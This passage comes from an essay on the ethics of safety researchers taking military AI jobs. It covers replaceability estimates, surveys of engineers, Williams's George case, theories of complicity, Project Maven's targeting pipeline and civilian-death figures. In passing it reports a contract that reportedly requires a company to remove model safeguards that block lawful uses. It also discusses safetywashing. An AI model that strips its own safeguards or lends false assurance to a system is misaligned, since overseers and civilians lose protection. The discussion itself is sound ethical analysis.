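| The person does only as much harm as the replacement | 7.4 | −0.4 |

Changing q alone never makes the tester's result negative or the engineer's positive. The tester's result depends most on how much good the work does. If superiors ignore the test reports, the tester achieves no more than the replacement would have, and taking the job does net harm. So the chance of changing a rule or decision, which was hard to establish from the department's record, matters more here than the number of other applicants.

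The engineer's talent lowers the score, because being hard to replace counts against taking a job that is mostly harmful. Exceptional people are often told to take a job because they are hard to replace, which is good advice if the job is mostly beneficial. An ordinary engineer, no different from the replacement, would score −1.4, entirely because of the one-in-five chance that the post would otherwise have stayed empty.

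Replaceability also reduces the good an insider does. If the next candidate for the testing job is another safety researcher, who would do 9 units of good and 6 of harm, the tester's result falls from 6.4 to 1.6. Anyone who discounts the harm because someone else would do it has to discount the good in the same way, and people tend to forget this when they already want the job.

The alternative job also has to be adjusted for who else would take it. The researcher with two offers might do 9 units of good and no harm at the civilian safety group. If the group has a 90 percent chance of hiring someone else who would do 8, then A is 9 − 0.9 × 8 = 1.8, and the defense job is better by 4.6. If the group would find nobody else, A is 9 and the defense job is worse by 2.6. The defense job is the same in both cases, so the researcher needs to know who would be hired instead at both employers.

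### Who else would accept

In spring 2020, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, emailed a survey to about 4,000 AI professionals at American companies. Only 160 replied. Of those who answered the main question, 38 percent felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department, nearly 40 percent felt neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*).

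Their answers depended heavily on the project. Each respondent read about one of five invented contracts. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86 percent were willing to do the work. The figure was 42 percent for augmented reality headsets that would make American soldiers more effective in battle, but that was only eight of 19 people. Headsets don't select targets, so the share willing to build targeting software could well have been lower.

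The most common response to the battlefield contracts was to avoid working on them, and very few considered resigning or protesting publicly. Someone who quietly avoids a project leaves it to a colleague, as the simple argument predicts.

A larger survey followed between December 2020 and April 2021. RAND's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* covered 1,178 software engineers and other technical staff at technology companies and defense contractors. Edwards (2022), in *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*, reports that at least a third of those from three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. But nearly 90 percent of all participants thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against foreign aggression.

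CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* adds that 71 percent of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. It also notes that RAND asked what people were comfortable with, while CSET asked what they were willing to work on. The two can differ, because an engineer might dislike a weapon but build it for the salary, or approve of it but prefer to design games.

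Both surveys predate ChatGPT and the war in Iran, and very few of the people contacted replied (1.1 percent in RAND's survey). People with strong feelings about the military may have been more or less likely to reply than others, so neither survey gives a reliable estimate of opinion across the industry.

The newest survey, *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), covered 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Forty-eight percent reported no concern about a military use of their labor, while 30 percent were concerned or strongly concerned. When respondents ranked six job factors by importance, pay came first on average and ethical concerns came last. The sample is small and mostly Canadian, and the researchers recruited through university departments and Reddit. The results are better evidence about junior programmers than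 about specialists who could test a frontier model.

The students often argued that someone else would take the job. One predicted that a company would hire a cheaper foreign worker who would do a worse job. But the students seem to have underestimated how many of their peers were concerned about military work. They guessed that 17 percent of people in the field were, but 30 percent of the respondents were. If job applicants make the same mistake, they will overestimate how easily an employer could replace them.

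However, even widespread reluctance may not keep a post empty, because the number of candidates can matter more than the share who object. If each suitable candidate independently has a 42 percent chance of accepting (the share willing to work on the headsets), the chance that at least one of n candidates accepts is 1 − 0.58ⁿ. That is 42 percent with one candidate, about 80 percent with three, and more than 99 percent with ten.

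Many people can do ordinary programming, but the size of that pool may soon matter less. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind researcher complained to Fortune that AI-driven automation was reducing headcounts across the industry. AI models could increasingly write routine targeting code, so employers would depend less on finding people willing to do it.

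The pool of people who can test deceptive models is much smaller, especially once a department excludes foreigners and people who cannot get a clearance. The department might still fill the post, but with someone who runs only the standard tests. This is why the invented tester's replacement does only 2 units of good even though q is high. The post may also stay empty for months while the replacement waits for a clearance. Even if the replacement then does the same harm or good, the delay makes some difference.

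Companies can be replaceable too. Palantir took over Maven after Google left, and when Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms in 2026, other developers accepted them. But the effect of a careful supplier leaving depends a great deal on which company replaces it, since the new one may agree to different limits. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, while Google's did not. He also read Google's contract as requiring the company to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use.

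### The people who move to other jobs

The formula compares two people in one post, but hiring someone affects other posts. If the researcher declines the testing job, a tester may leave a contractor to take it. The contractor may then recruit an engineer from a bank, and the bank may hire a graduate. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours called this chain of replacements the "Iteration Effect" in a philosophy thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012), and argued that a proper analysis has to count the consequences at each link.

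If the researcher accepts the job, the rival candidate is also free to work elsewhere. *Replaceability with differing priorities*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who take a job someone equally suitable would have filled may mostly advance the priorities of those they displace. Those priorities are probably similar to their own at a charity, but may not be in defense. A rival who loses the testing job could go to a company that builds autonomous drones. If that move does 3 units of net harm, the researcher's result falls from 6.4 to 4.0, because there is an 80 percent chance that the rival would otherwise have been in the testing office. The rival might equally secure a data center against theft, which would raise the result.

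Nobody can follow such a chain very far. *There are at least four ways of thinking about replaceability*, another online essay, suggests comparing oneself with a person who is only just good enough to enter the field, because after everyone has moved along, the lasting change may be that one such person gets in or stays out. The essay treats the total difference between the world where one takes the job and the world where one doesn't as the correct measure, but expresses uncertainty about how much cruder methods mislead people in practice. It gives only a 20 percent chance that they cause substantial and avoidable career mistakes at least a tenth of the time.

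Joining a field also enlarges its supply of labor. With more applicants, employers can fill posts faster or pay less, and some of them respond by creating more posts. In a standard model of supply and demand, one additional worker raises total employment by

d / (d + s).

Here d is the percentage by which employers cut jobs when wages rise by 1 percent, and s is the percentage by which the same rise increases the number of people willing to work. If d is 0.5 and s is 1, an additional worker increases total employment by a third of a job, so q is only about two-thirds, even if every opening has plenty of applicants.

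Defense contractors may behave roughly like this. Government offices usually have set pay scales and a set number of posts, so an additional applicant will not create a new post but might fill an empty one. The department's responsible AI office is mostly empty, so q seems low there. An applicant could ask whether the office failed to find people or stopped looking, since a new employee may not achieve much in an office that the leadership has abandoned.

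MacAskill observes that employers have to pay more for morally controversial work because fewer people want it. This suggests that refusals have some effect even when every post gets filled. Each refusal makes the work slightly more expensive, so an employer with a fixed budget can afford slightly less of it. This effect is tiny, but many engineers individually contribute only a tiny amount of harm too.

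80,000 Hours recommends asking the employer what it would do if it could not hire the researcher. It might have two other good candidates, or it might have been looking for a year. Recruiters have a reason to flatter candidates, so the researcher could also ask how long the post has been open and what the last person in it went on to do.

### George the chemist

Suppose taking the job would reduce the total harm. The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought a person might still be right to refuse it. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), he imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. George's health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which puts a strain on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare.

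George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he replies that the laboratory will carry on whether or not George joins. If George refuses, the job will certainly go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and will probably pursue the research more zealously. The older man wants George partly because he is alarmed by the other chemist's zeal.

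Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. On the facts as described, they should tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong and also objected to how obvious it would seem to a utilitarian.

Williams's objection concerns integrity, by which he means roughly the connection between a person's deepest commitments and what the person does. He starts from the idea that people bear a special responsibility for their own actions that they do not bear for other people's. George may have built part of his life around opposing these weapons. A utilitarian has to treat that opposition as one source of satisfaction among many, which George should give up whenever doing so increases total satisfaction. Here it does so only because another chemist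 is eager to make weapons. The other man's plans would therefore decide what George does with his life, and Williams thought this would cut George off from his own actions.

Williams thought George's horror expressed a conviction, and that George would already have lost that conviction if he saw the horror only as an unpleasant feeling to weigh. He was not saying that George should refuse because he would feel terrible. A consistent utilitarian would call George's guilt irrational and give it little weight if the research really would go better with him there.

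Williams also did not think that a person should always refuse to do something terrible. He compares George with Jim, a traveler who finds soldiers about to shoot 20 captives. The captain offers to release 19 of them if Jim shoots the other one himself. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, but that the choice was harder than a utilitarian would suppose. One possible difference between the cases is that the 20 captives are standing in front of Jim and begging him to accept, while George's potential victims are hypothetical or far away. People considering defense jobs are usually closer to George, because they are choosing a career and nobody can tell them which people they would save.

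### What consequentialists reply

Some consequentialists accept that George should take the job. They argue that the people whom the weapons might kill have more at stake than George does, and that by refusing he would protect his own moral purity at their expense. Williams acknowledged that this charge can be unsettling, but answered that it persuades George only if he already sees the matter as a utilitarian would.

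80,000 Hours mentions other consequences that might justify a refusal, such as damage to a person's character and reputation, and the risk of encouraging others to take such jobs. Williams thought such effects too weak to change the answer for George, since hardly anyone is watching him. They might be stronger for a well-known safety researcher, whose colleagues and students would notice a move to a targeting program. George's character also matters because the older chemist wants him for his scruples, which he may lose after ten years among weapons researchers.

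MacAskill grants that Williams may be right about George but argues that most people are in a different position. They may have no deep commitment against the work, or may have misunderstood what their commitment requires. MacAskill's example is Friedrich Engels, who hated his family's firm but worked there to help pay for Karl Marx's research. Engels opposed capitalism and the job helped him oppose it, so MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by staying than he would have by quitting.

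This reply works well for many safety-motivated people. If their deepest aim is to prevent a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI, and a defense job serves that aim, they are like Engels. But others who worry about AI are like George, because their deepest commitment is never to help kill people unjustly. The same job can threaten their integrity, and showing that a rival would kill more people does not answer that objection.

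A person could take a position between Williams and the utilitarians by counting harm they do more heavily than harm they fail to prevent. If the invented tester counts their own 6 units of harm double, the result falls from 6.4 to 0.4, and at slightly more than double it turns negative. Williams would probably not have been satisfied with this, because he thought George should first try to understand his convictions, and he warned against merely adding them to the sum. Theories of shared responsibility also differ on whether a tester does the harm or only contributes to it.

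Williams makes George's decision much easier than it would be in real life by making it certain that the rival will get the job if George declines. Suppose George would do 6 units of harm and the rival 10, with no benefits from either. Leaving aside what else George could do, the formula favors accepting only if q, the chance that the rival would get the job, is above 60 percent. George's only information about q comes from a man who wants him to accept.

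### If George can slow, redirect or report the work

George might do more than work without enthusiasm, as Oskar Schindler did in MacAskill's example. Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them less efficient than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Almost everyone admires this, which suggests that working for a terrible institution is not always wrong. But Schindler succeeded because he had unusual control over his factories and a plan to rescue particular people.

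An employee has less room to slow the work down. If George's results fall far enough behind, the laboratory will dismiss him and hire the zealous chemist. He can probably be somewhat slower than his rival for a long time, or much slower for a short time. Working slowly on purpose also requires him to deceive his colleagues every day, which undermines the integrity he is trying to preserve. On a military AI team it could also be dangerous, because an engineer who delays work on a targeting program might delay the correction that would have kept a school off the target list.

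Redirecting the work changes the case more. If the laboratory let George work on gas masks and antidotes, he would be acting on his opposition to chemical weapons, and Williams's objection would lose much of its force. Some of it would remain, because an army with good masks can use gas with less risk to its own troops. A safety-motivated engineer might similarly try to move from a targeting team to one that tests for errors or secures models against theft. It would be wise to get that assignment in writing before accepting the job, since an employer who hires someone for targeting may have no reason to allow the transfer.

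If George can report the work, he might even use the job to oppose it. He could discover that the laboratory is breaking the law or hiding an accident, and tell someone with the power to stop it. The zealous rival would never do this, so q hardly reduces the value of George's report. His chance of success depends on whom he can tell. Since 1997, most governments have belonged to a treaty that bans chemical weapons and provides for international inspectors. Military AI has no comparable inspectors, so an engineer who finds something wrong in a targeting program would usually have to report it first to the department that ordered the program.

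## The complicity of engineers who build parts of weapons and surveillance systems

Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. An engineer may share the blame for what a department does with their work, even if the department could easily have replaced them. Philosophers disagree about what counts as contributing, which matters to engineers whose code is several steps away from any weapon.

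### How a component reaches a strike

Project Maven includes detectors that recognize objects in images, as well as the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that displays what they find. A strike that uses it goes roughly like this:

1. Drones, satellites, radars and other sensors send in data. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS.
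2. Image detectors label possible targets, which appear in yellow boxes on a user's screen.
3. An analyst accepts or rejects the labels. Language models can help by searching documents, finding patterns across thousands of detections and suggesting courses of action.
4. An algorithm ranks the units that could attack a target, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. A commander approves the strike, the user sends the order through the platform, and a crew releases the weapon.

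The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the platform also suggested munitions and directions of attack in Iran. According to the defense publication Janes, Palantir staff indicated that users can automate parts of the software until a person only has to approve the target.

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, describes how quickly one officer agreed with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." In an Army exercise series in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Copying targets by hand between those systems gave staff chances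 both to catch mistakes and to introduce them.

In bulk surveillance, an agency collects the calls, messages or location records of a large number of people. Software transcribes and translates them and links those that share a phone number or a face. A model picks out records for an analyst, who writes a report, and police or soldiers may act on it months later. The engineer who improved the transcription will probably never learn whose voice it was. The customer can also change. Millar (2026) reported for France 24 that Palantir, which supplies Maven, won a contract worth nearly $30 million to build an AI system for US immigration enforcement. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has denied that there was ever a sense that the Defense Department would use AI products for domestic surveillance (Mathews 2026).

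Four kinds of worker, all of whom might call themselves remote from the killing, know and control quite different things:

| Worker | Usually knows | Usually controls |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting engineer | The purpose of the software and its error rates in tests, but few details of actual strikes | What the detector looks for and how sure it must be before a box appears |
| General-purpose model engineer | Which customers the company has announced | The model's abilities and refusals, but little after delivery |
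| Tester who can block release | The intended use, the failures and the gaps in the tests | Whether this version goes into service, unless a superior overrules the tester |
| Security engineer | Which systems need protection, though perhaps not what they do | Who can copy or alter them |

Outsiders know even less. In February 2024, Central Command's technology chief said that Maven had helped identify the more than 85 targets hit in one night of strikes in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, calls this the first such public statement about particular American strikes.

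### Rival accounts of responsibility

The philosopher Christopher Kutz developed the broadest of the main accounts of complicity in *Complicity* (2000). He argues that people who intentionally participate in a wrong are accountable for what others do as part of it, "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Pauer-Studer 2018, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*). To participate intentionally, a person must mean to do their part in a shared project. Kutz's best-known case is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single airman affected how many people died. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a philosophy blog post, an airman who didn't care what had happened because he had made no difference to it would be morally defective.

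Kutz also discusses an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines. He holds the engineer complicit for continuing to work with the company, even if the engineer doubts its aims. Another character, Miriam, has pacifist leanings but works in a university laboratory on technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the department's larger project, so she cannot sincerely claim that she intends only to do lab work.

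Pauer-Studer objects that many people manage this easily because they are good at rationalizing. Atenasio (2018) argues in *Co-responsibility for Individualists* that theories based on intentions fail to explain why taking part in a group's wrongdoing should make a person responsible for what the other members do.

On a causal account, an accomplice has to make a difference. *Complicity and Causality* (Gardner 2007) distinguishes principals, who commit a wrong themselves, from accomplices, who make a difference through what the principals do. In late 2017, special operations troops in Somalia found Maven's detectors useless and disconnected them. If those troops had carried out a wrongful strike after disconnecting them, a causal theorist would say that the detectors' engineers had no part in it. Kutz could still hold the engineers accountable if they meant their work to serve the campaign.

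On a causal account of complicity, being replaceable does not by itself excuse an engineer. If an engineer's code finds the truck that a missile then hits, the engineer contributed to that strike, even if a colleague's code would otherwise have found the same truck. The argument that someone else would do the work concerns how much worse a person's choice makes the world, not whose work led to a death.

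In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each press a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. Together they cause agony. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act alone harms nobody. He limits the relevant group to the smallest number of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, so bystanders cannot be added at will. His argument suits software with hundreds of contributors, whose individual improvements may have no visible effect on any strike. It suits surveillance even better, since each new data source may reduce each person's privacy only slightly.

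Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, treat complicity as a matter of degree. Chiara Lepora worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the book draws on the experience of aid workers who had to deal with militias. How blameworthy a contributor is depends on four things:

- how bad the main wrong is
- how responsible the contributor is for helping, which depends on what they knew and whether they acted voluntarily
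- how much the help contributed, or might have contributed
- how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

Helping with a wrong is more serious when the wrong could not happen without the help, or when the helper took part in the planning. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary, also lists reversibility and closeness to the wrong as factors. A person who detests the purpose can still be to blame, because knowingly contributing is enough.

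These accounts consider one contributor at a time. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to say that any of them is responsible for it. The mistaken strike on the Iranian girls' school in Minab, which killed at least 123 children, is an example. Besides relying on an outdated record, the military missed a note identifying the target as a school, according to the technology site The Decoder. Commanders can order an optional extra check of the intelligence behind a target, but it remains unclear whether anyone did.

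An unreleased Pentagon review also blamed staff cuts and overreliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarized in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Sources had earlier told Semafor that people were at fault (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Both accounts could be true, since people decide how much to rely on a system. In July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found that the government had still not given a final account.

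Thompson held each official responsible to the extent that they helped cause the outcome and did not act out of ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected blaming only the person at the top or blaming the whole organization. In Minab, those responsible might include the analyst who left the record unchanged, the commander who approved the target and the officials who cut the staff. They would also include software engineers if, for example, the engineers knew that the platform displayed old records as though they were current. Ignorance would be a weaker excuse if the engineers could have found out by asking.

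### Four workers and one wrongful strike

Suppose a commander uses Maven to attack a wedding after ignoring signs that the guests are civilians. The accounts mostly agree that the engineer whose detector found the cars outside is complicit. The engineer meant the software to help forces choose targets, knew that it would, and contributed substantially to the attack. On Lepora and Goodin's view, the engineer is less to blame for not intending an attack on civilians, but still bears some blame. If the analyst found the wedding on an ordinary map instead of with the detector, the engineer is not complicit on a causal account but may still be on Kutz's.

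Engineers who build general-purpose models are much harder to judge. Sofia Liguori, who later resigned from Google DeepMind, joined in 2023 and first worked on AI to route power through the electrical grid. Biddle reports that she began to question her role when she learned of Google's contract to supply Israel's military with AI tools. The day after the company announced its classified Pentagon contract in April 2026, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday.

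Kutz's argument about Miriam does not easily apply to such an engineer, because improving a model that schools and hospitals use makes sense without any military project. The land mine engineer is a closer match, since that engineer's company also made consumer products. By that comparison, an engineer who stays after the announcement is complicit. Lepora and Goodin would also consider the announcement important, because what a contributor knows affects the blame. On a causal account, the announcement doesn't change whether the model contributed to the attack on the wedding, but it may affect whether anyone should blame the engineer for that contribution.

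In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer separated workers who make what soldiers need to fight from those who make what soldiers need to live. He was discussing which workers an enemy may attack, but many people judge complicity similarly, and think worse of an arms maker than of an army's baker. A language model that both ranks military courses of action and drafts leave forms serves both kinds of need.

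If the system cannot enter service without the tester's approval, that approval is essential in a way that no single engineer's code is. A tester who knew that the detector often mistook wedding convoys for military ones, and approved it anyway, could be more to blame than the engineer who built it, even though the tester may look like the most innocent of the four. Gardner allows that merely failing to prevent a wrong can sometimes make a person an accomplice, but he thinks it often does not, partly because people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's. That is a poor excuse for a tester, whose job is to stop unsafe releases.

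If the detector worked well and the commander misused it, the tester is much less to blame. On Kutz's view, the tester still took part in preparing a weapon system for use. On the causal account, the tester's approval still contributed to the misuse, but the tester had little reason to expect this particular wrong.

The accounts disagree most about the security engineer. If nobody tried to break into Maven that month, its defenses made no difference to the attack on the wedding, and a causal theorist has little reason to call their designer an accomplice. But in the précis of their book, Lepora and Goodin (2017) also count contributions that are only potentially causal, so defenses that nobody tested could count slightly. For Kutz, the answer depends on the project the engineer means to join. Someone who guards a model's weights so that criminals cannot copy them takes part in a different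 project from someone who keeps a targeting system running during a bombing campaign, though the two might install the same software.

### Whether the end use is wrong

An attack on a wedding is plainly wrong, but many military uses of AI are not. If a strike is justified, the engineer is not complicit in a wrong. In 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to help Ukraine find Russian targets, passing along 267 on its busiest day. People who think Ukraine was right to resist the invasion may well admire this help. The same program later supported the war in Iran, and Claude, used through a Palantir system, reportedly helped US forces capture Venezuela's president. An engineer who wrote code used in all three operations could approve of the first and condemn the other two.

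John Forge argues in *Designed to Kill* (2012) that weapons research is wrong whatever the war. His case runs roughly as follows:

1. The primary purpose of a weapon is to harm, and it can defend or deter only because it can harm.
2. People who design weapons give others the means to harm and are responsible for doing so.
3. Providing the means to harm needs a justification.
4. A good justification would have to cover everything people will do with the design, and no designer can know that.
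5. So designing weapons is wrong.

The fourth premise is the most original. A rifle designed to defend one country can kill people in dozens of others over the next 70 years. Software is even easier to copy than a rifle, although an object detector may become useless sooner. According to Manson's book, early Maven models correctly detected less than 30 percent of objects in unfamiliar terrain. The data and training methods last longer than the models, and another team can reuse them.

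The obvious objection is that people may defend themselves. If Ukrainians may shoot at invading troops, presumably somebody may make their guns. Forge's argument concerns designing new weapons, so he could still allow a defender to use existing ones. But a country that stops designing weapons may lose to an aggressor that continues. Forge can answer that aggressors eventually acquire the new designs too, which is often true but does little to help a country under attack now. His premise about ignorance also seems too demanding. Doctors cannot know what their patients will do after they recover, and we normally ask people to weigh the risks they can foresee. For weapons those risks are large, so the argument better supports a strong presumption against this work than a ban.

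Just war theory offers a more selective test. It distinguishes whether a country has a just cause for war from whether its forces fight justly, for example by sparing civilians. Walzer thought that ordinary soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill each other, and that only their leaders are answerable for the cause. Jeff McMahan rejects this in *Killing in War* (2009). He argues that people lose their right not to be attacked by being responsible for an unjust threat. Soldiers who defend their country against aggression are not responsible for one, so soldiers on the unjust side wrong even the enemy troops they kill.

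If McMahan is right, accuracy cannot make work on an unjust war acceptable. A detector that never mistook a civilian for a soldier would still help kill soldiers who had kept their right not to be killed. His view is also more permissive than Forge's, because someone who helps a just defense may not be contributing to any wrong. Engineers would have to judge whether the war is just, and McMahan warns against trusting a government's word on it. Opposing sides can rarely both have a just cause, so many soldiers who believe their leaders must be mistaken.

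Some people reply that engineers shouldn't make this judgment, because an elected government decides when to fight and a programmer who obstructs it puts a private opinion above everyone else's vote. In *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), David Estlund defended a careful version of this view, arguing that soldiers can be bound to obey even a mistaken order to fight if a fair democratic process honestly examined whether the war was just. But a duty to obey orders doesn't oblige anyone to apply for the job, so his argument is a better defense of people who accept these jobs than an objection to those who decline them.

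Public opinion gives the democratic argument some support. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, and found that the public conditionally accepts military AI, with fully autonomous lethal force the least popular use in every country. But approving of a kind of technology is far from authorizing a war. Voters also cannot properly examine what a government hides, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The argument also applies differently to Liguori, an Italian living in London, who had no vote on what the American military did with her company's models.

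The law matters most in surveillance. The same program can transcribe a suspect's calls under a warrant or everyone's calls without one. A change in the law or in how officials interpret it could therefore make an engineer's finished work part of an abuse, even if the code stays the same.

Military rules can change just as easily. Shortly before Maven reached Somalia, President Trump designated part of the country an area of active hostilities, and his administration loosened the rules for American forces there. Those rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Leaving doesn't necessarily end an engineer's contribution. Google let its Maven contract expire in 2019 after employees protested, but the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020.

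Engineers cannot foresee every future user of their work, but they can consider the likely ones. Any American system that stays in service for four years will be in use during a presidential election. Someone who would help only under the current leadership, or only because they expect the next one to be better, is relying on something the contract does not guarantee. Blame should probably depend on what an engineer could reasonably expect when doing the work. An engineer who was not at fault but later learns of an abuse may still owe something, such as a warning to former colleagues.

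### Whether better targeting saves civilians

Many people who build targeting systems defend the work by saying it saves lives. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul, carried out without Maven, killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team wrote that they would be alive if resistance at Google had not delayed the program. Palantir also told reporters that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The idea is plausible, since a model might detect a child at the edge of a video when a tired analyst would not.

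Whether it reduces the total number of deaths depends on two quantities. If N is the number of strikes and r is the average number of civilians killed per strike, then

civilian deaths = N × r.

Better targeting can reduce civilian harm per strike, but it also makes strikes easier to carry out, which tends to increase their number. If forces strike ten times as often, harm per strike has to fall by 90 percent to keep total harm the same. CSIS credits Maven with about a tenfold increase in strikes on the first day of the Iran war. However, a faster first day does not necessarily mean more strikes over a whole war, and a shorter war might spare civilians in other ways.

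Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. These figures come from Pentagon data published in 2024, and today's models are probably better.

Recognizing an object is also only part of the problem. During the 2019 raid on the leader of the Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle in the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two friends of a survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, according to Shabibi (2026) in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. He said the three were farm laborers on their way home, but the military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and that detection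 led to the deaths of two farm laborers.

Shabibi also compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia for the two years before and after Maven arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
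| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

If the number of civilians killed per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. This does not prove that Maven caused either increase, because the looser rules could explain much of both, and nobody outside the military knows which strikes used AI. But the figures count against the claim that Maven made the campaign safer for civilians overall, because any improvement was too small to offset the other changes.

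Commanders' choices can matter far more than recognition errors. The Defense Department has accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). One strike hit a port that American forces had targeted, and a better image detector would have found the port just as easily.

AI may be most promising for checking targets that people have already chosen. Since the school strike in Minab, Central Command has tightened its procedures and used more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. A model that compared every old record with recent satellite images might have flagged the school. To show that such tools save lives overall, the department would have to publish the number of strikes and the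 deaths per strike with and without the tools, under similar rules. Until it does, an engineer has good reason to believe that a particular tool could save civilians but little reason to assume that Maven as a whole does.

### Reducing harm from inside

Some insiders have clearly reduced harm or been in a position to. After a 2022 plan to protect civilians, the Defense Department assigned about 200 people to the work, according to ProPublica. They helped commanders list schools and religious sites to avoid, and suggested smaller weapons where many civilians lived nearby. WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* reports that Hegseth cut these teams by 90 percent.

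A person who persuades a commander to remove a school from the target list reduces the wrong. On Lepora and Goodin's account, that person also contributes less to it and clearly does not share its purpose. They add that complicity, though wrong in itself, can be the right choice when it is the only way to achieve some greater good. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, argues more strictly that an accomplice's contributing act is always blameworthy. Both views are compatible with regret about the people the insider could not protect, but only Lepora and Goodin's supports the claim that taking the job was right.

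The same work can also make more killing possible. Suppose a tester's improvements halve the civilian deaths per strike, from 0.4 to 0.2, and the commander, reassured by the results, orders 200 strikes instead of 100. The tester can truthfully report a much safer system, but forty civilians die either way. If the war is unjust, McMahan would also count the enemy soldiers killed in the extra strikes.

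Pauer-Studer's own account helps explain how people miss this. She argues that people can be complicit when their description of their job does not fit the institution they work in. Her example is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who prosecuted camp officers for corruption and unauthorized killings while the state ran those camps for mass murder. Morgen could see himself as a defender of justice only by leaving out what the camps were for. Nothing in American military AI is comparable to the SS, but a tester can check for the same mismatch in a much milder case. "I stop unsafe systems from going into service" is a fair description if the tester has stopped some or could. It is misleading if superiors overrule every objection and then cite the testing as proof that the system is safe.

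## Whether safety work speeds up military AI

The commander who orders more strikes because a tester has made them safer is one case of a broader objection to defense jobs. On this view, safety-motivated people who take these jobs speed up military AI more than the next candidate would have, and the extra harm outweighs the harm their work prevents. The objection covers four effects, which differ a lot in size:

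- *Direct capability work*: a researcher improves what a system can do, perhaps while trying to make it safer.
- *Assurance*: tests and documentation persuade commanders to field a system or rely on it more.
- *Reputational cover*: a respected name makes a program look more careful than it is.
- *Military money*: defense grants pay for research and train students, which enlarges the whole AI field.

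Safety researchers can find it hard to avoid direct capability work. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives the example that making a model more truthful may also make it more capable in general. It recommends that safety researchers report both effects and avoid projects that raise general capabilities. The overlap is often more obvious in military work. An engineer who makes a drone's detector harder to fool protects bystanders but also gives the army a better drone.

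A safety researcher who joins a defense office probably gives it reputational cover only if they are well known to outsiders. According to *Safetywashing* (2024), work by safety teams or famous safety researchers is often labeled as safety research by default. A defense office that hired a famous safety researcher might get the same benefit of the doubt, though nobody seems to have measured this.

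### When better testing leads to more failures

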